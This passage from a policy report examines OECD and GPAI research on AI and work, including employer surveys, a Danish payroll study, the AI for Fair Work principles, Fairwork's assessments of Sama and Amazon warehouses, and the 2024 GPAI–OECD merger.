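On that wider question, the OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI*, published in August 2026, was sceptical. Young people, and graduates in particular, were having more trouble finding work, but the trend had begun before the rise of models such as ChatGPT. Young workers are also often on fixed-term contracts and are usually among the first to suffer when hiring slows. This is a good argument against blaming AI for the whole problem, but a weaker one for ruling out any effect, since AI could be helping to sustain a trend that began for other reasons.

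Employers' worries seem to have shifted from older workers, whom they considered especially vulnerable in 2022, to people at the start of their careers, whom the OECD singled out in 2026. Low-skilled workers were a concern in both years. The shift may partly reflect differences in the surveys' respondents and questions. It would also be consistent with generative AI taking over the kind of routine office work that companies used to give to beginners.

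### What the surveys miss

Similar shares of AI users (11%) and other employers (12%) cut staff, but this is weak evidence that AI does not reduce employment, because firms that adopt AI are not a random sample. If they were already growing faster than the rest, AI could slow their hiring considerably and they would still report more staff than a year earlier.

Something like this happened in Denmark, which is not on the OECD's list of countries. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used monthly payroll records to follow firms that first used AI in 2023, and compared each firm's employment with the path it had already been on. By late 2025 adopters had fallen 11% further behind their path than non-adopters, because they had hired fewer people rather than laid staff off. The shortfall was 25% in occupations exposed to AI and 7% in others. The effect was still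 too small to show up in employment across the economy, which fits the OECD's view that there is no widespread displacement.

The Danish results differ from the OECD's on firm size. The OECD found a larger risk at large employers, whereas Bonin and colleagues found the whole gap in firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent staff. One possible reason is that a large company plans a reduction and attributes it to AI, while a small one doesn't replace someone who leaves. Its manager may not think of this as a cut or connect it with AI. The difference could also come from the countries or dates studied.

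Surveys have other limitations. A survey of workers misses people who lost their jobs and have not found another, and a survey of employers misses firms that closed because a competitor used AI better. A company can also stop using freelancers without changing its headcount. Employers may misjudge the reasons for their own decisions, or prefer to blame AI for cuts they made because sales were poor. Payroll records avoid some of these problems, but they do not show whether workers fear losing their jobs or how they experience constant monitoring. The OECD's surveys are most useful on these subjects.

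Expectations about AI's effect on employment depend on how far ahead people look. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but executives on average expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three. The OECD's question about the next year would miss most of such a gradual change. Employees surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* expected a 0.5% increase, so workers are not always more pessimistic than executives, although a sizeable minority in the OECD's survey feared for their own jobs.

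### The G7 labour ministers

The G7 labour ministers addressed AI at work in an action plan in 2024, and a compendium of national practices followed in 2025. Both cover subjects that ELS had been studying. The OECD has also reviewed recent policies in the G7 countries, the European Union and some Latin American economies, and sorted these policies into six areas. The broadest covers skills, inclusiveness, automation and productivity. The other five are discrimination, workers' privacy and data, health and safety, social dialogue, and openness about how AI systems reach decisions and who is accountable for them.

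Most of these have a counterpart in the Principles. The OECD found that governments mostly dealt with AI through their existing labour policies. The most developed policies specific to AI at work promoted skills and adoption, while measures on privacy, transparency and accountability were still emerging. Governments have therefore done most on the parts of the Principles that place the fewest demands on employers. Businesses rarely oppose training people to use AI, but a duty to explain a rejected job application or limit monitoring restricts how they can use software they have bought.

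## The Global Partnership on AI's working group on the future of work since 2020

From 2020, GPAI's working group on the future of work, made up of outside experts, studied AI at work through interviews and case studies, while ELS relied mainly on surveys and labour market statistics. GPAI had its secretariat at the OECD.

### GPAI before the merger

Governments founded GPAI to advance the values of the OECD's 2019 Recommendation through research and practical projects. Canada, France and the OECD agreed that the OECD would host the secretariat (GPAI, 2024). Countries could join GPAI without belonging to the OECD, as India and Serbia did. Every GPAI member had accepted either the Recommendation or a word-for-word copy of its principles in GPAI's terms of reference. GPAI was therefore formally tied to the AI Principles, but its tie to ELS was much looser.

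GPAI's experts worked in four groups covering responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Nationally funded centres in Montréal and Paris supported them, and a centre in Tokyo had joined by 2024. The Paris centre, at the French computer science institute Inria, was the contact point for the future of work group.

That group's mandate was close to ELS's own research programme. The experts were to analyse how AI affects workers and their surroundings, how employers and workers can prepare, and how to preserve job quality, inclusiveness, and health and safety, and to look at education and training. According to GPAI's *The Future of Work Working Group*, the group had 27 experts from 15 countries in 2020 and 34 a year later. Of those 34, 25 came from science, seven from industry, one from a government and one from a trade union. Union representation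 later grew. The membership list in the OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* has 25 participants, including people from French, Swedish and Danish unions.

### The observer from ELS

The same list has one observer, Stijn Broecke, whose affiliation it gives only as "OECD". Broecke led ELS's future-of-work team, so ELS did have an observer. Janine Berg of the ILO was a full participant.

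GPAI's published descriptions of the group do not specify observers' rights. Under the rules for the merged partnership, observers contribute to discussions but do not take part in decisions, and the working group probably followed a similar practice. Broecke could still advise, and *AI for Fair Work Report* (Cant, Graham and colleagues, 2022) names Broecke among ten advisers to the project on workplace standards. Berg was also an adviser, reviewed the report and later co-led the project. The ILO thus had a larger documented role in the partnership's main project on labour standards than the OECD's labour directorate did, even though the OECD hosted the partnership.

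Some OECD labour research reached the group. Cant and colleagues used the OECD Job Quality Framework, which Cazes, Hijzen and Saint-Martin had set out in a 2015 paper in the OECD's series on social, employment and migration research. The framework measures job quality by earnings, security and working environment. Cant and colleagues derived from it the test that a new AI system at work should reduce the demands of a job and give the worker more resources, such as autonomy and chances to learn. The framework is general research on job quality, however, and predates ELS's work on AI. There is no similar sign that ELS used the group's case studies in its own papers.

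### Collecting cases instead of statistics

In its first five months the group gathered 53 examples of companies using AI. The experts wrote a questionnaire on why a company had adopted a system, whether workers had helped design it, how people interacted with it, and how it affected jobs and working conditions. They called their conclusions exploratory. One was that companies needed more dialogue about AI with unions and other workers' representatives, which Principle 2.4 also encourages.

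From 2021 the group recruited students to find more cases. It coached them, gave them a common questionnaire and paid them for the cases they collected. Three successive cohorts took part, in Europe and Canada, Japan, and Mexico, where the 2023 interviews focused on gig workers. In 2022 the group started an "AI Living Lab" to publish the cases and compare them with its principles for fair work.

Cases collected this way cannot show how common anything is, because students interview the people they can reach, and a company whose AI project failed may not want to discuss it. ELS's surveys of thousands of workers and employers are much better for estimating shares, but they mostly record answers to questions the researchers thought of in advance.

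GPAI's methods differed most clearly from those of ELS in a 2024 study of generative AI in Latin America. ELS, like many other researchers, estimates an occupation's exposure to AI by comparing its tasks with what the technology can do. GPAI's researchers instead interviewed more than 60 workers, managers, union leaders and business representatives in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. They chose jobs that looked vulnerable, including call centre work, graphic design, copywriting and software development. The interviewees mostly described AI as helping software developers, although exposure studies had suggested it would replace many of them.

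The interviews are weak evidence about what would happen later, because adoption in the region was still limited and coding tools have improved greatly since 2024. The group also reviewed recent papers in a 2023 policy brief and drew attention to 281 million workers, nearly 9% of the world's workforce. It was still unclear whether generative AI would replace or assist them.

### Ten principles for fair work

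AI for Fair Work was the group's most direct attempt to turn the OECD AI Principles into rules for employers. It began in October 2021 with GPAI funding and a team at the Oxford Internet Institute, most of whom came from Fairwork, a research project that rates companies on their working conditions.

One inventory already contained 173 sets of AI ethics principles, but Cant and colleagues thought most were "inadequate" for the workplace and reflected the interests of managers, owners and shareholders. They reviewed 311 publications, interviewed 21 people, held a focus group and received 117 responses to a survey on their draft. Fairwork listed Uber, Microsoft, the ILO and the British data protection regulator among those it consulted.

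The result was ten principles, nearly all with benchmarks for employers. Three of them show how far the team went beyond the 2019 OECD text:

| Subject | OECD AI Principles, 2019 | AI for Fair Work, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and appeal | People adversely affected by an outcome should be able to challenge it, using plain information | Employers explain both how a system generally behaves and why it made a particular decision; an appeals body with strong worker representation can overturn the decision |
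| Workers' voice | Governments use social dialogue to help bring about a fair transition | Employers bargain with unions when they introduce or substantially change an AI system; without a union, they consult workers at least once a year |
| Safety | Governments promote responsible use of AI at work, with safer workers as one aim | A system that allocates tasks must not be able to demand an unsafe pace, and workers help to decide what pace is safe |

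Cant and colleagues also disagreed with relying on a human supervisor to check a machine's decisions, arguing that supervisors often lack the time, knowledge or incentive to overrule the machine. Many frameworks rely on such supervision, and the OECD text calls for a "capacity for human determination". The team preferred to give workers a right to appeal against decisions that affect them. They also argued that an employer should not use a system that cannot meet the minimum standards, however large the benefits.

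The OECD text already had labour clauses, so the charge that it neglected work goes too far. Cant and colleagues did not single it out, and they presented their own principles as a way to apply it to work. Their criticism of its practical use was better justified. A warehouse manager who read the OECD's labour clauses would not learn whether a target of 180 items an hour was acceptable, or whom to consult before setting it.

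But making the principles more precise meant taking sides. An employer could accept everything in the OECD text and still refuse to bargain over each new system or to seek a living wage for everyone in its supply chain. Workers' representatives also gave eight of the 21 interviews, compared with five for the private sector. The team had sought them out to correct their absence from earlier debates, which is a fair reason, but the choice makes the ten principles one reading of the OECD text rather than a neutral summary of what governments had agreed.

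### Sama: five points, then three

During fieldwork, workers kept raising basic matters such as pay and contracts, so in 2023 the team changed the principles again, reducing the ten to five, on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only after the first. On its archive page, the OECD calls the five principles the "revised AI Principles", which is misleading because the OECD Council had no part in them, and the Council's own AI Principles set no standard for wages or the length of contracts.

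The team's first test was at Sama, a company in Kenya and Uganda whose employees label images and other data for training AI. Sama had a reputation as an ethical employer and asked for the assessment itself. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) reports 46 interviews. The researchers found some workers through the company and others through personal contacts, without Sama's knowledge, which made it harder for managers to choose who was interviewed.

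At first, Sama appeared to meet none of the five principles. Workers described unpaid overtime, one- or three-month contracts that ran on for years, sexual harassment, intrusive screen monitoring and a "culture of fear". After seeing the findings in August 2023, Sama made or promised 24 changes. It committed to a living wage, which meant raises of up to 15% for about 4,000 people, and limited the working week to 45 hours, or 58 with overtime. Sama's final score was five out of ten.

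The way Sama explained its labelling software to workers impressed the researchers but earned it no point. Explanation counts towards the second point for management, which a company can earn only after the first, and Sama had missed the first because of how managers treated people. The rule is defensible, since an explanation is of little use to someone who is afraid to complain, but it makes the score a poor guide to how well a company handles AI itself.

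Alex Shee, one of the group's experts, was Sama's lead collaborator on the study, and later documents list Shee as the group's co-chair. This is a potential conflict of interest. The researchers stated that Sama did not pay for the work and could not veto the findings, and the severity of their first assessment supports this.

More seriously, the score was based partly on promises. When Fairwork (2025) returned, it could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 commitments, and the score fell to three. Sama had stopped monitoring screens and tied contracts more closely to the length of projects, but had not made one-year contracts the default. Its living-wage calculation left out the cost of feeding workers' dependants. Many of the 32 workers interviewed still feared retaliation.

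The fall from five to three does not mean that conditions got worse, since Fairwork found some improvements but now gave points only for practices already in place. It also had less access because Sama did not let it visit the sites or survey the whole workforce. Sama made or promised another 22 changes during this second assessment, including higher minimum salaries and pay for compulsory meetings. Outside scrutiny seems to have led Sama to change, but the 2023 result overstated how much.

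### Amazon's British warehouses

The other study covered people who work under AI systems. For the *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*, Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 workers, visited two sites in Manchester and questioned managers. They gave Amazon no score because the study was exploratory.

In the older warehouses, workers walked 15 kilometres or more a day to fetch and store goods. In the newer ones, robots bring the shelves to them. They walk less, but they stand alone at a fixed station for most of a ten-hour shift and work at a faster pace. One worker described a rate of about 70 items an hour at a manual site and an expected rate of 180 or more at a robotic one. Almost everyone interviewed had persistent aches and pains.

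Workers did not know how Amazon calculated their targets. Amazon told a parliamentary committee that it based site targets partly on the average pace of the previous four weeks. This can push the pace up without any manager ordering it. When temporary workers who want a permanent contract work as fast as they can, the average rises, and so does everyone else's target. Several interviewees said something like this had happened.

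Amazon denied setting rates by "faceless algorithms" and said its goals were safe and achievable. It also reported more than 50% fewer injuries in 2022 than other transport and warehousing businesses. That comparison is relevant to overall safety, but it does not show whether robots made Amazon's own work more exhausting, and official injury reports can miss the everyday pain that workers described. The interviews are also limited, because 22 people cannot represent a workforce of about 75,000, and a pay dispute and strikes were going on at the time.

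An Amazon camera system films workers as they put products on shelves, and staff elsewhere review the footage when the software cannot reliably determine where an item went. Amazon said it informed workers that their data went abroad, but one interviewee thought the footage stayed on the system as a record. Under OECD AI Principle 1.3, people should know when they interact with AI at work. This wording falls short here because a worker could know that without knowing who reviews the footage.

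### The 2024 merger

In 2023 GPAI's members failed to agree on a new arrangement for hosting the secretariat. They extended the old one to 30 June 2024 and considered either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or combining GPAI with the OECD's work on AI. GPAI's Executive Council chose to combine them, approved the terms on 26 June and sent them to ministers for written approval within two days.

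The merged partnership kept the GPAI name and took in all members of both organisations on an equal footing. Every member country has a seat in the Plenary, the main decision-making body, which decides by consensus and approves the work programme and publications. A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions, and ministers meet as a Council to give general direction. Unions, businesses and civil society attend the Plenary as observers. The secretariat is part of the OECD and depends mainly on the OECD's AI budget. GPAI proposed that members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, down from €54,000.

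GPAI's experts joined those of ONE AI, the OECD's network of AI specialists, in a single community. ONE AI had six groups at the time, on subjects such as privacy, risk and AI incidents, but unlike GPAI it had none on work. The concept note gave no role to ELS or ELSAC. The Plenary's co-chairs for the rest of 2024 were to be India and the Slovak chair of the Working Party on AI Governance, which belongs to the digital policy side of the OECD.

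The merger also changed who could approve a report. Previously, the working group had agreed to release the Sama study and the ten principles, with a notice that they expressed the experts' personal opinions. Now a publication needs the Plenary's approval to carry the GPAI and OECD logos. Experts and the national centres can still run their own projects under a related brand after members have had three weeks to comment. These projects receive no money from the partnership's budget.

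Several of the group's reports came out in December 2024, after the merger, but the experts had planned them before it. The OECD therefore added a disclaimer to its archive of the group's work, saying that GPAI and OECD members had not approved the reports and that readers should not take them as members' positions. Nobody can cite the reports as OECD policy, but the disclaimer does not mean that governments rejected the findings on Sama or Amazon.

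### Responsibility for work in 2026

The OECD's *The Future of Work*, a web page on joint OECD and GPAI work, still described the working group's mandate in the present tense in November 2026. It did not name the group's current members or a unit responsible for the subject. Most of the page covered OECD labour market research, such as a 2024 paper by Green on online job advertisements in ten countries. Green found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, the share of advertisements in which employers asked for originality had risen from 25% to 33%. The OECD placed this research above GPAI's reports but did not connect the two.

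Formally, the Plenary decides whether the partnership works on labour questions, and the secretariat carries out its decisions. In practice, ELS produces most of the OECD's new evidence on the subject, including the 2026 surveys of workers and employers. Fairwork has continued its company assessments under its own name and has used a new version of its AI principles since 10 November 2025.
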